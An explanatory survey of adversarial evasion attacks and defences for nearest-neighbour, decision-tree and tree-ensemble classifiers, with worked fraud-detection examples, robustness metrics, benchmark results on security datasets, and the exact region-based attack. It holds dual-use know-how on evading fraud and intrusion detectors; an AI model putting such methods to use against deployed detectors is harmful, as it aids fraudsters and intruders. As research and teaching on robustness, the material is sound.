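# Adversarial attacks and defences for nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests

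## The classifiers, the attacker and the measures of robustness

A classifier assigns a label to an input, for instance "fraudulent" or "legitimate" to a card payment. An adversarial example is an input close to a given one that the classifier labels differently. Most research on adversarial examples concerns neural networks, where altering an image too slightly for the eye to notice can change its label. Simpler and older classifiers have the same weakness, including k-nearest neighbours, decision trees, and the two common ways of combining many trees, random forests and boosted trees.

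These classifiers are still widely used on tabular data, meaning records in rows and columns. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) say tree models remain in use in health care and finance because they need little computation and their output is easy to explain. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) lists card-fraud detection and medical diagnosis among the uses of tabular classifiers, and says boosted trees have historically performed best on such data. Boosted trees are also widespread in credit scoring, according to *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025). Network intrusion detection is another common application. In fraud and intrusion detection, the person who supplies the input often gains from a wrong label, so it matters how far an input has to move before the label changes.

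### From input to label

Suppose a bank classifies card payments by two features, the amount and the frequency of recent payments, each rescaled from 0 to 10. A new payment arrives with amount 4 and frequency 2, written (4, 2).

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN) stores the training data, finds the k stored points closest to the input, and outputs the most common label among them. Suppose the bank has stored two fraudulent payments, at (5, 2) and (9, 2), and two legitimate ones, at (2, 2) and (4, 5). The new payment is at straight-line distances of 1 and 5 from the fraudulent payments and 2 and 3 from the legitimate ones. The classifier outputs "fraudulent" with k = 1, but "legitimate" with k = 3, by two votes to one.

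A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, each comparing one feature with a threshold, until the input reaches a leaf that holds a label. For example, suppose a tree grown on other data first tests whether a payment's amount is at most 7. If it is, the tree labels the payment legitimate. If not, the tree tests whether the frequency is at most 6, and labels the payment legitimate if it is and fraudulent otherwise. This tree labels the payment at (4, 2) legitimate after one test. Because each test involves a single feature, the inputs that reach a given leaf fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. The fraud box here contains every payment with amount above 7 and frequency above 6.

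A random forest consists of many trees, each grown on a random sample of the training data and usually with a random choice of features at each split. The trees vote on the class, so if three trees output "legitimate", "fraudulent" and "legitimate", the forest outputs "legitimate".

Boosting grows the trees one after another, and each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left. Each tree outputs the number in the leaf that the input reaches, and the label depends on whether the sum of these numbers is above zero. If three trees output −0.8, +0.3 and +0.1, the sum is −0.4, which means "legitimate". If a slightly larger amount moves the payment past a threshold in the second tree, to a leaf with the value +0.9, the sum becomes +0.2 and the label flips, although the outputs of the other two trees have not changed.

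In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) use one rule for both kinds of ensemble. Each leaf has a vector with one entry per class, and the ensemble adds up the vectors of the leaves that the input reaches and predicts the class with the largest total. For the forest above, the sum of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) is (2, 1).

Nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests are usually called non-parametric. MIT's *Non-parametric Models*, a chapter of course notes, calls the name misleading because such methods do have parameters, but their number can grow with the data and isn't fixed in advance. Nearest neighbours fit this description, since twice the data means twice as many stored points. Trees fit it less well. A tree that grows until each leaf holds a single class will add leaves as data come in, but practitioners often cap the depth,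 and a tree of depth D has at most 2^D leaves however much data there is. In one experiment by Gerlach and colleagues, the deepest forests had trees of depth 9, so each tree had at most 512 leaves. More data can shift the thresholds of such a tree without adding leaves.

Like nearest neighbours, a capped tree still predicts locally. The label depends on training points near the input, which for a tree means the points in the same leaf. Attacks and defences for this family rely on that property. Adversarial pruning, for example, deletes training points so that points with different labels are no longer close together.

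### The attacker

The attacker takes an input x and submits x′ = x + δ in its place, where the size of the change δ may not exceed a budget r. Three norms are in common use for measuring that size. With d features and δᵢ for the change in feature i, they are:

- ℓ1: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|
- ℓ2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)
- ℓ∞: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

Raising the amount of the payment at (4, 2) by 3 and its frequency by 4 is a change of size 7 in ℓ1, 5 in ℓ2 and 4 in ℓ∞. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, observe that ℓ1 favours attacks that change a few features, while ℓ∞ favours attacks that make small changes spread evenly over all of them. They also treat ℓ0, which counts the changed features. For the same r, the ℓ∞ budget permits every change that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets permit, and others too, so a robustness figure means little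 unless the norm is stated.

None of these norms suits tabular data especially well. A change of 0.1 counts the same in every feature, so the result depends on how the analyst has scaled the columns. Yang and colleagues scale every feature to run from 0 to 1. The norms also don't reflect what an attacker can do. A fraudster, for example, can pick a smaller amount but cannot make an account older. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) argues that the similarity measures used for images do not transfer to tables for reasons like these. If an analyst codes four professions as 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first and last are three times as far apart as neighbours on the list, with no basis in the data. Gerlach and colleagues code categories this way, and use only ℓ∞ because it is the most studied norm. Where all features are yes-or-no, any two different inputs lie at ℓ∞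 distance exactly 1.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full access to the classifier. For a tree, this means every threshold and leaf value, and for k-NN it means the training points, since they are the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption but defends it as a way to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be labels alone or include a confidence score. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge. Even a white-box attacker usually has no gradient to follow with these classifiers, because the output stays constant until the input crosses a boundary.

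The attacker described above changes only the input to a trained classifier. This differs from poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data before or during training and so changes the classifier itself.

### Robustness radius, astuteness and adversarial accuracy

The robustness radius of a classifier f at an input x is the distance from x to the closest input with a different label. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, define it as an infimum, which amounts to

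ρ(f, x) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : f(x′) ≠ f(x) }.

The infimum is the greatest lower bound of these distances, and it need not be the distance to any adversarial example. In the tree above, the corner of the fraud box nearest to (4, 2) is (7, 6), which counts as legitimate because fraud requires an amount above 7 and a frequency above 6. Points just beyond the corner are fraudulent, so the ℓ2 radius is exactly 5 although no fraudulent payment lies at that distance. Yang and colleagues write a minimum instead of an infimum, but the difference is negligible in practice.

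The definition compares f(x′) with f(x) and makes no reference to the true label. A classifier can therefore be robustly wrong. The extreme case is a constant classifier that labels every payment legitimate. No adversarial example exists for it, so its radius is infinite everywhere, and it never catches a fraud. Here it is beside the tree on four test payments, all of which the tree labels correctly:

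| Payment (amount, frequency) | True label | ℓ2 radius, tree | ℓ2 radius, constant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | legitimate | 5 | ∞ |
| (8, 4) | legitimate | 2 | ∞ |
| (10, 9) | fraudulent | 3 | ∞ |
| (7.5, 8) | fraudulent | 0.5 | ∞ |

Demanding a minimum radius at every conceivable input would make matters worse. Any classifier that uses two labels has inputs arbitrarily close to the boundary between them, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, only a constant classifier could pass. They look instead at inputs drawn from the data distribution D, and they require correctness as well as robustness. The result is astuteness at radius r:

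ast(f, r) = Pr over (x, y) drawn from D of [ f(x) = y and ρ(f, x) ≥ r ].

At r = 0 the condition on the radius always holds, so astuteness is ordinary accuracy. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) uses a slightly stricter version, which requires the classifier to output y at every point within distance r, including those at exactly r. The two versions can differ only where the radius is exactly r.

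Nobody knows the distribution in practice, so the measurable counterpart is adversarial accuracy, the same share computed on m test examples:

AdvAcc(f, r) = (1/m) × the number of i with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and ρ(f, xᵢ) ≥ r.

At r = 1 the tree scores 3/4 on the four payments and the constant classifier scores 1/2. Requiring correctness means the constant classifier no longer gets a perfect score, but it can still beat the tree. At r = 4 the tree scores 1/4, because only the payment at (4, 2) still counts, while the constant classifier still scores 1/2. On a test set with 99 legitimate payments for each fraudulent one, the constant classifier would score 0.99 at every radius, which is as misleadingly high as its plain accuracy.

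Published definitions differ on this point. Gerlach and colleagues define adversarial accuracy as the share of samples whose predicted label stays the same under every permitted change, and do not separately require the label to be correct. Taken literally, that formula gives a constant classifier an adversarial accuracy of 100%.

### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from certificates

Computing ρ(f, x) exactly can take a lot of computation, so much of the literature uses bounds on it instead. An attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples. If it finds one at distance u from x, the closest one can be no farther away, so ρ(f, x) ≤ u. If it finds none, the failure gives no bound on ρ(f, x), since a better search might have succeeded.

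A certificate is a proof that no change of size up to l alters the label at x, so ρ(f, x) ≥ l. Verification is the search for such a proof. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) sets out this relation between attacks and verification for trees, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) does so for nearest neighbours.

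For the payment at (4, 2), a crude attack that raises amount and frequency by equal steps first enters the fraud box just past (8, 6), at an ℓ2 distance of about 5.66. This is an upper bound on the radius. A crude certificate uses only the fact that every fraudulent payment has a frequency above 6. The frequency must therefore rise by more than 4, so the radius is at least 4. An exact attack computes the distance to the box, which is 5. This is an upper bound because there are fraudulent payments at distances as close to 5 as one likes, and a lower bound because the computation also proves that none is closer. An exact attack therefore also provides the largest possible certificate.

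Often it is enough to know whether any adversarial example exists within a fixed distance r of an input. Chen and colleagues point out that anyone who can answer this for any r can find the distance to the nearest adversarial example by binary search. Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves that no adversarial example exists within r.

The bounds for single inputs also apply to whole test sets. An attack that misses some adversarial examples overestimates adversarial accuracy, while a verifier that fails to prove some robust inputs robust underestimates it. Wang and colleagues (2018) had no certificates in their experiments and approximated astuteness by resistance to standard attacks, so their figures may be too high.

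*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested a random forest and a boosted-tree model (XGBoost) as detectors of malicious network traffic. Under SimBA, a black-box attack, the models caught 99.8% and 99.3% of the altered attack traffic, respectively, at the largest budget. But SimBA tries only the two ends of each feature's permitted range and can skip past a tree's thresholds, so these figures could have reflected a weak attack. The researchers therefore also solved the evasion problem exactly for both ensembles, which confirmed that the models were robust to the permitted changes. They had not expected this result, because earlier attacks designed for tree ensembles had succeeded.

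## Why methods built for neural networks do not carry over

A neural network's output changes continuously with its input, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are. The best-known attacks and the most common defence depend on these two facts. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising each input feature slightly would increase the loss. It then changes every feature by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent repeats this in smaller steps. Adversarial training, the defence, uses such attacks to generate examples and trains the network on them with their correct labels.

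Yang and colleagues give three reasons why nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests need methods of their own:

- In many cases these classifiers have no gradients for an attack to follow.
- Adversarial examples made for models with gradients fail to transfer, which means that they do not fool these classifiers as well.
- Adversarial training appears to be ineffective.

Experiments bear out each of these only in part.

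### No gradient inside a leaf or a cell

An attacker who cannot compute a gradient can try to estimate it from the model's outputs. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, is an attack of this kind. It raises one feature j by a small step h, observes how the loss L changes, and divides:

gⱼ = [L(x + h·eⱼ) − L(x)] / h,

where eⱼ has a 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. This estimate is a finite difference.

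The three boosted trees from the earlier example output −0.8, +0.3 and +0.1 for the payment at (4, 2), a sum of −0.4. Suppose the second tree tests whether the amount exceeds 4.5, and no other threshold lies nearby. With h = 0.01, ZOO submits a payment at (4.01, 2). Every test has the same result as before, so the payment reaches the same three leaves and the sum is still −0.4. The loss depends on the input only through the sum, so the estimate for the amount is exactly 0, and the estimate for the frequency is 0 for the same reason. ZOO therefore has no direction to follow, although an amount just above 4.5 would raise the sum to +0.2 and flip the label.

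The same happens with 1-NN. The stored payment closest to (4, 2) is the fraudulent one at (5, 2), and it remains the closest after a move to (3.99, 2). The label changes only below an amount of 3.5, halfway between (5, 2) and the legitimate payment at (2, 2). All inputs that share a nearest stored point form that point's cell, and the output is constant throughout the cell. The output jumps at the edge of a cell or leaf, so it has no gradient there.

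The estimates are zero because the step is short. With h = 1, ZOO would query the boosted trees at (5, 2) and the sum would rise by 0.6, showing that a larger amount is harmful. Kantchelian and colleagues built a fast attack on tree ensembles that works this way. For every feature, it computes how the ensemble's sum would change in each interval between thresholds. It then makes the single most damaging change and repeats until the label flips. So the missing gradient stops an attack that examines only the immediate surroundings of an input, but an attacker can still compare outputs on either side of a threshold.

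### Adversarial examples made for other models

An attacker can also get around the missing gradient by attacking a substitute model that has gradients, then submitting the resulting examples to the real target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) tested how well this works between five kinds of model: neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and 1-NN. The tests used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images with 784 grey-scale pixels each.

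A smooth substitute for 1-NN can be built from the same training data. For an input x, every stored point z votes for its label with weight e^(−‖z − x‖²), so near points count far more than distant ones, and the output is each label's share of the total weight. The two fraudulent payments hold about 95% of the weight at (4, 2) and about 92% at (3.9, 2). The 1-NN label is "fraudulent" at both points, but the falling share shows that reducing the amount brings the payment closer to the boundary. The fast gradient sign method can follow the gradient of this share.

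Papernot and colleagues attacked trees directly, and believed their attack was the first for this classifier. It starts at the leaf that the input reaches and searches for a leaf with another label under the same parent, moving up one level at a time until it finds one. It then changes the features that the tree tests on the way to the new leaf. The attack isn't designed to minimise the change, and leaves that are neighbours in the tree may be far apart in the input space. In the two-test tree from the previous section, the fraudulent payment at (7.5, 8) reaches a leaf that shares a parent with the leaf for frequencies of at most 6. The attack therefore lowers the frequency by 2, although lowering the amount by 0.5 would have been enough.

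In the transfer experiment, decision trees were the most vulnerable of all the models, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29% of the adversarial examples, depending on which model the attacker had used to make them. The rate was 87.42% for examples made against logistic regression. Nearest neighbours and neural networks resisted examples made against other kinds of model. Yang and colleagues cite this experiment for their claim that adversarial examples fail to transfer, but it supports the claim only for nearest neighbours.

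The high transfer rates for trees may partly reflect fragility to any large change. The fast gradient sign method moved each pixel by up to a quarter of its range, which is enough to cross many thresholds whatever the direction. Papernot and colleagues also found that a tree is harder to imitate than 1-NN. When they trained neural networks on labels obtained by querying each target, the networks agreed with 1-NN on up to 86% of test images, but with the tree on at most 63%. An attacker who has to learn a substitute from queries alone may therefore succeed less often against a tree than the transfer rates indicate.

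Wang and colleagues later confirmed the result for 1-NN on three datasets. Attacks that used a substitute model trained on query responses were less effective than attacks with full access to the training data. They were also less effective when the substitute was a neural network than when it was the smooth nearest-neighbour model, whose structure resembles the target's.

### ZOO and Square Attack on security data

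Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how much a weak attack can inflate the apparent robustness of random forests and XGBoost. They trained both on four security datasets: one of phishing web addresses (48 features) and three of network traffic, UNSW-NB15 (43), NF-ToN-IoT (10) and HIKARI-2021 (83). They rescaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1 and allowed ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3.

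Besides ZOO, they ran two attacks that do not estimate the slope of the loss at the input. Square Attack needs the model's scores. It randomly changes groups of features and keeps a change if it increases the loss. HopSkipJump needs only labels. It finds a point on the boundary between two labels by binary search, then samples inputs around that point to estimate which way the boundary runs. This estimate is not zero because the labels differ on the two sides of the boundary.

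Their robustness index is the accuracy under attack, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3. If an attack never succeeds, the index equals the ordinary accuracy.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | Index, ZOO | Index, HopSkipJump | Index, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
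| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

On the phishing data, XGBoost's index was 0.980 under ZOO, almost equal to its ordinary accuracy. Square Attack lowered the index to 0.362, below the 0.5 that a constant classifier would score on these balanced classes.

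ZOO did more damage to the forests than to XGBoost. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to averaging over trees, which they say makes the forest's output smoother, though that output is also constant between thresholds. The forests probably had more thresholds, because their trees were deeper (up to 12 levels, against 6 for XGBoost on the phishing data). A step of a given length would then cross a threshold more often.

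They also tested whether ZOO had failed because it made too few queries. On the phishing data, XGBoost's index stayed at 0.970 when they raised the share of features that ZOO examined from 12% to 100%, and at 0.920 when they raised the number of successive steps from 20 to 200. The forest's index fell slightly, from 0.957 to 0.926 in the first test and from 0.843 to 0.820 in the second. On UNSW-NB15, examining more features lowered XGBoost's index from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above the 0.299 under Square Attack. Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that ZOO fails on the phishing data because the trees' output is flat, and that a larger budget would not fix this. But neither test varied the length h of the finite-difference step, which determines whether ZOO crosses a threshold.

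The figures in the table come from single runs on 300 test examples, or 120 for HopSkipJump. The paper is also inconsistent in places, giving the forest's index under ZOO on UNSW-NB15 as both 0.806 and 0.949. The main finding is better supported. Over five random seeds, the average gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost was between 0.534 and 0.575 on every dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035. ZOO made 980 queries per phishing example at each budget while Square Attack made 150, so the unequal query budgets favoured ZOO. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor. The paper lists no competing interests, and its code is public.

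More seriously, the attacks could produce impossible inputs. According to the paper, each phishing feature has two or three possible values. After rescaling, a feature's neighbouring values (if evenly spaced) are at least one standard deviation apart, so a change of 0.3 cannot turn one permitted value into another. Any success through these features depends on in-between values that no real web address has. The low indices show that Square Attack searches these models far better than ZOO does, but they are weaker evidence of what a phisher could achieve.

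### Adding adversarial examples to the training data

Adversarial training works on a neural network because the network can lower its loss on adversarial examples by adjusting weights that affect its output over a wide range of inputs. A nearest-neighbour classifier has neither weights nor a loss. The closest equivalent is to attack each training point and add the altered copy to the training set with the same label. Wang and colleagues tried this as a baseline for 1-NN.

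A small example shows how it can backfire. Suppose 1-NN uses only the amount, and has stored a legitimate payment at 0 and a fraudulent one at 10. The boundary is at 5, so each payment is 5 away from it. The defender now moves a copy of each payment towards the other by a budget of 6. This puts a legitimate copy at 6 and a fraudulent copy at 4. The stored labels, in order of amount, are now:

| Amount | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
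|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | legitimate | fraudulent | legitimate | fraudulent |

There are now three boundaries, at 2, 5 and 8, and each original payment is only 2 away from the nearest one. With a budget of 3, the copies would land at 3 and 7 and the single boundary would stay at 5, so the defender would gain nothing. The copies pass each other whenever the budget is more than half the distance between two differently labelled points. Adversarial pruning removes points instead of adding them.

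With many features, an attacker can also avoid an added copy by changing direction, because the copy determines the label only of inputs that are closer to it than to any other stored point. The defender could attack the enlarged classifier and add more copies, but each round also creates new boundaries.

Trees can react differently because a leaf pools many training points. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes how trees are usually grown. The algorithm picks the split that best separates the classes, using a measure such as Gini impurity (how mixed the labels are on each side), then repeats this within each part. Altered copies of training points can change which split is best.

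Suppose 50 legitimate payments have an amount of 4.9 and 50 fraudulent ones have an amount of 5.1. Frequency separates the classes less cleanly but with a much wider gap. Of the legitimate payments, 48 have a frequency of 2 and two have a frequency of 8, while 48 of the fraudulent payments have a frequency of 8 and two have a frequency of 2. A tree with a single split will use an amount of 5 as its threshold, which classifies every payment correctly. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can push every payment across that threshold.

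The defender therefore adds a copy of each payment with its amount moved by 0.5 across the threshold. Splitting at an amount of 5 now misclassifies all 100 copies. Splitting at a frequency of 5 misclassifies only 8 of the 200 points, so the retrained tree splits on frequency. It misclassifies 4% of the original payments, but an attacker has to change the frequency by 3 to get any of the others misclassified. This helps only if the tree stops growing after that split, because a deeper tree could isolate the misclassified points in narrow boxes and end up with boundaries as ragged as those of 1-NN.

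This account fits the experiments of Yang and colleagues, in which adversarial training made 1-NN easier to fool on eight of nine datasets but single trees harder to fool on six.

Rajhans and Khawarev also retrained their models after adding Square Attack examples equal to 25% of the training set. On the phishing data, XGBoost's index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 (0.362 in their main table) to 0.755, while its ordinary accuracy fell by 0.001. On UNSW-NB15, the forest's index rose from 0.184 to 0.340 and XGBoost's rose by 0.075. XGBoost's index there also rose by 0.081 under HopSkipJump, an attack not used in its retraining, which suggests that the improvement was not specific to Square Attack. The phishing forest's index fell from 0.769 to 0.720. Rajhans and Khawarev think a budget of 0.3 was too aggressive for a model that was already fairly robust. Although retraining helped the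 UNSW-NB15 forest, it still classified only 7% of examples correctly at the largest budget.

Like neural networks, boosted trees are trained by minimising a loss, though one tree at a time. Kantchelian and colleagues used this in a defence called adversarial boosting, which they applied to telling the digit 2 from the digit 6. Before growing each new tree, they altered all 11,876 training images to fool the current ensemble, changing at most 28 of the 784 pixels in each, and added the altered images to the training data with their correct labels. Over 1,000 rounds, this produced more than 11 million adversarial examples.

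The adversarially trained ensemble had a slightly lower test error than the ordinary boosted model, 0.20% against 0.25%, and an attacker had to alter more pixels to fool it than to fool any other model tested. But smaller changes, as measured in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, were now enough to fool it. The ensemble had become more robust to large changes to a few pixels, but more sensitive to small changes spread over many. So a test that uses only the kind of attack the defender trained on can miss a loss of robustness to other kinds.

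### From separate methods to general ones, 2016 to 2020

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues contributed the smooth substitute for 1-NN and the heuristic attack on single trees. The same year, Kantchelian and colleagues contributed an exact attack on tree ensembles, which superseded that heuristic, and a defence called adversarial boosting. Nearest neighbours had no comparable defence until 2018, when Wang and colleagues made 1-NN more robust by removing training points. They tested it with the smooth substitute and with an earlier direct attack that uses the nearest stored point of another label to choose a direction.

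In 2019, research on trees turned to training. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced robust splitting, which judges each split after an adversary has moved the points near the threshold, and applied it to single trees and XGBoost. Andriushchenko and Hein developed boosted trees with provable robustness the same year. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) notes that a black-box attack by Cheng and colleagues works on tree ensembles. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell described an exact attack on 1-NN.

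Two new methods for robust splitting followed in 2020, according to *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021). TREANT is more flexible because it lets the user describe the attacker's abilities with rules, but it is slow because it runs an iterative solver for every split. GROOT is faster because it computes the worst-case Gini impurity efficiently.

Yang and colleagues, also in 2020, objected that researchers had treated these classifiers one by one, without general principles. That is slightly overstated for attacks, since they use a black-box attack from Cheng and colleagues that applies to every classifier they study. Their proposal relies on two properties these classifiers share. First, they predict locally, so a defender can separate the classes in the training data once and then train any of the classifiers on the result. Second, they divide the input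 space into convex regions (regions that contain the straight line between any two of their points), each with a single label. An attacker with full access can therefore measure the distance from an input to each region with another label and choose the closest region.

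## Decision regions as convex pieces, and the exact attack they allow

Finding the point in a convex region closest to an input is a routine optimisation problem, because a search that keeps getting closer cannot get stuck before reaching the closest point. Yang and colleagues use this in their region-based attack, which searches the convex regions of a nearest-neighbour or tree classifier one at a time.

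A convex polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a list of linear constraints, such as 2z₁ + z₂ ≥ 5. A classifier f is (s, m)-decomposable if the whole input space can be divided into s convex polyhedra P₁, …, Pₛ, each with at most m constraints, so that f outputs a single label yᵢ throughout Pᵢ. Neighbouring polyhedra may share a label. The two numbers determine how long the attack takes, since s is the number of regions to search and m limits the size of each search.

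### Counting regions and constraints

For 1-NN, the regions are the cells of the stored points, which together make up a Voronoi diagram. An input z belongs to the cell of a stored point a, and not to that of b, if ‖z − a‖² ≤ ‖z − b‖². Both sides contain ‖z‖², which cancels and leaves

2(b − a)·z ≤ ‖b‖² − ‖a‖².

This constraint is linear in z. Its boundary is the bisector of a and b, the flat surface of points equally far from both. With n stored points there are n cells, and each cell has n − 1 constraints, one for every other stored point.

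For k-NN, the label depends on which k stored points are nearest, so there is one region for each set of k points, or n choose k regions in total. An input lies in the region of a set U if every point in U is at least as close to the input as every point outside U. Comparing the k points inside U with the n − k points outside takes k(n − k) constraints. With the bank's four stored payments and k = 3, there are four regions with three constraints each. With 2,000 stored points and k = 3, there are about 1.33 billion regions.

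When k is even, votes can tie. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers only odd k. It notes that if the whole numbers on a line have alternating labels and k = 2, every input has a tied vote. If ties always go to the same label, the prediction is constant within each region. But if the closest neighbour breaks ties, the prediction can change inside a region, and the count above is too low.

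The derivation also requires the classifier to choose its neighbours by ℓ2 distance, because the squared terms cancel only in that case. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) notes that cells need not be convex under other norms. For example, suppose 1-NN uses ℓ1 distance and has stored (0, 0) and (4, 2). The points (3.5, −4) and (1.5, 4) are both closer to (4, 2), but the point halfway between them, (2.5, 0), is closer to (0, 0). The attack still works if the attacker's change is measured in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞, because that norm is chosen separately.

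A decision tree with L leaves and depth D has L regions, one per leaf. Each region has at most D constraints, one for each test on the path to its leaf. Yang and colleagues prove this for linear decision trees, a wider class whose tests can compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. The regions are then general polyhedra instead of boxes.

An ensemble's output depends on which leaf the input reaches in each tree, so each region is the overlap of one leaf from each of the T trees. There are up to L^T ways to choose the leaves, and each leaf contributes at most D constraints.

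| Classifier | Regions (s) | Constraints per region (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1-NN, n stored points | n | n − 1 |
| k-NN, n stored points | n choose k | k(n − k) |
| One tree, L leaves, depth D | L | D |
| T trees, L leaves and depth D each | up to L^T | DT |

A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, so a forest of 100 such trees has up to 32^100 combinations of leaves, or about 10^150. Many of these are empty, for instance because one leaf requires an amount of at most 4.5 and another requires more than 7. Yang and colleagues found that most potential regions were empty in forests trained on real data.

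The number of features also limits how many regions can be non-empty. The 100 trees contain at most 3,100 thresholds. With two features, these thresholds cut the plane into a grid of at most 1,551 × 1,551 cells, about 2.4 million, and every region with area contains at least one whole cell. Two of the nine datasets that Yang and colleagues used have two features. Searching the grid might have been practical for those two, although Yang and colleagues describe exact attacks on forests as infeasible.

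### The exact region-based attack

To attack an input x, the region-based attack finds the closest point of every region whose label differs from f(x), then keeps the closest of these points:

min over i with yᵢ ≠ f(x) of [ min over z in Pᵢ of ‖x − z‖ ].

The inner minimum is a convex program, meaning that it minimises a convex function over a convex region. Its form depends on the norm:

- For ℓ2, it is a quadratic program, which minimises the squared distance subject to the region's linear constraints.
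- For ℓ∞, it is a linear program with one extra variable t. The program minimises t while requiring −t ≤ zⱼ − xⱼ ≤ t for every feature j, so t ends up equal to the largest change. It has d + 1 variables and m + 2d constraints.
- For ℓ1, each feature has its own limit tⱼ, and the program minimises their sum. It has 2d variables and again m + 2d constraints.

An attacker who wants one particular label can run the same search over only the regions with that label.

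For example, suppose a 1-NN classifier stores A = (0, 0) and C = (2, 2) with label 0, and B = (4, 2) with label 1. The input (1, 0) is at ℓ2 distance 1 from A, 2.24 from C and 3.61 from B, so the classifier outputs 0. Only B's cell has label 1, so the attack needs to search only that region.

A shortcut that considers only the boundary between B and the input's nearest neighbour, A, fails here. Their bisector is the line 2z₁ + z₂ = 5, and the point on it closest to the input is (2.2, 0.6), at a distance of 3/√5, or about 1.34. This point is 2.28 from both A and B but only 1.41 from C, so it falls in C's cell and still has label 0.

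B's cell has a second constraint, because its points must also be at least as close to B as to C. This requires z₁ ≥ 3. The full quadratic program is to minimise (z₁ − 1)² + z₂² subject to

2z₁ + z₂ ≥ 5 and z₁ ≥ 3.

The second constraint requires z₁ to increase by at least 2. The point (3, 0) achieves this without changing z₂, and it satisfies the first constraint because 6 ≥ 5. The robustness radius is therefore 2, and the shortcut would have understated it by a third.

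The point (3, 0) is equally far from B and C, so its label depends on how the classifier breaks ties. Barceló and colleagues break ties in favour of the positive label, so if label 1 is the positive one, (3, 0) is itself an adversarial example. The radius is 2 however ties are broken.

Projecting the input onto each bisector in turn can also fail to find the closest point of B's cell. If the input is (1, −1.5) instead, its projection onto the A–B bisector is (2.8, −0.6), which lies in C's cell, and its projection onto the B–C bisector is (3, −1.5), which lies in A's cell. The closest point of B's cell is the corner where the bisectors meet, (3, −1), at a distance of 2.06. Wang and colleagues (2019) note this problem and that the number of intersections of bisectors can be exponential. The quadratic program finds the right corner without listing them all.

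Wang and colleagues also refute an earlier claim that the closest adversarial example always lies on the straight line from the input to a stored point with another label. In the original example, the line from (1, 0) to B does not enter B's cell until (3, 1.33), at a distance of 2.40. This overestimates the distance to the closest adversarial example, and they show that such an overestimate can be arbitrarily large.

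### Why the attack is exact, and how long it takes

The attack is exact because the regions cover the whole input space. Any adversarial example x′ lies in a region labelled f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the attack has searched that region and found a point at least as close to x as x′ is. So no adversarial example is closer to x than the attack's output. The output lies in a region with another label, or on its edge, so there are adversarial examples at its distance from x or arbitrarily close to that distance. This distance is therefore the robustness radius.

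Yang and colleagues state this result in their Theorem 2, with a running time of s · poly(m, d) for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, where poly(m, d) is a polynomial in m and d. The attack solves at most s convex programs, one per region. Each program has a number of variables proportional to d and at most m + 2d constraints, and standard methods solve such programs in polynomial time.

For 1-NN, s is n and m is n − 1, so the whole attack takes polynomial time. It needs only the n − 1 inequalities that define each Voronoi cell, and their number does not depend on the number of features, d. The attack does not construct the Voronoi diagram, which takes a great deal of computation when there are many features. According to Wang and colleagues (2019), that computation grows with n^⌈d/2⌉, which is n^13 for 25 features.

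An exact attack that runs in polynomial time can still be slow. Wang and colleagues report that a commercial solver needed 20 seconds for one quadratic program with n = 6,000. In the full MNIST data, about 54,000 stored images have a different label from any given test image. Solving one program for each of them at 20 seconds apiece would take 12.5 days per test image, though much faster searches exist.

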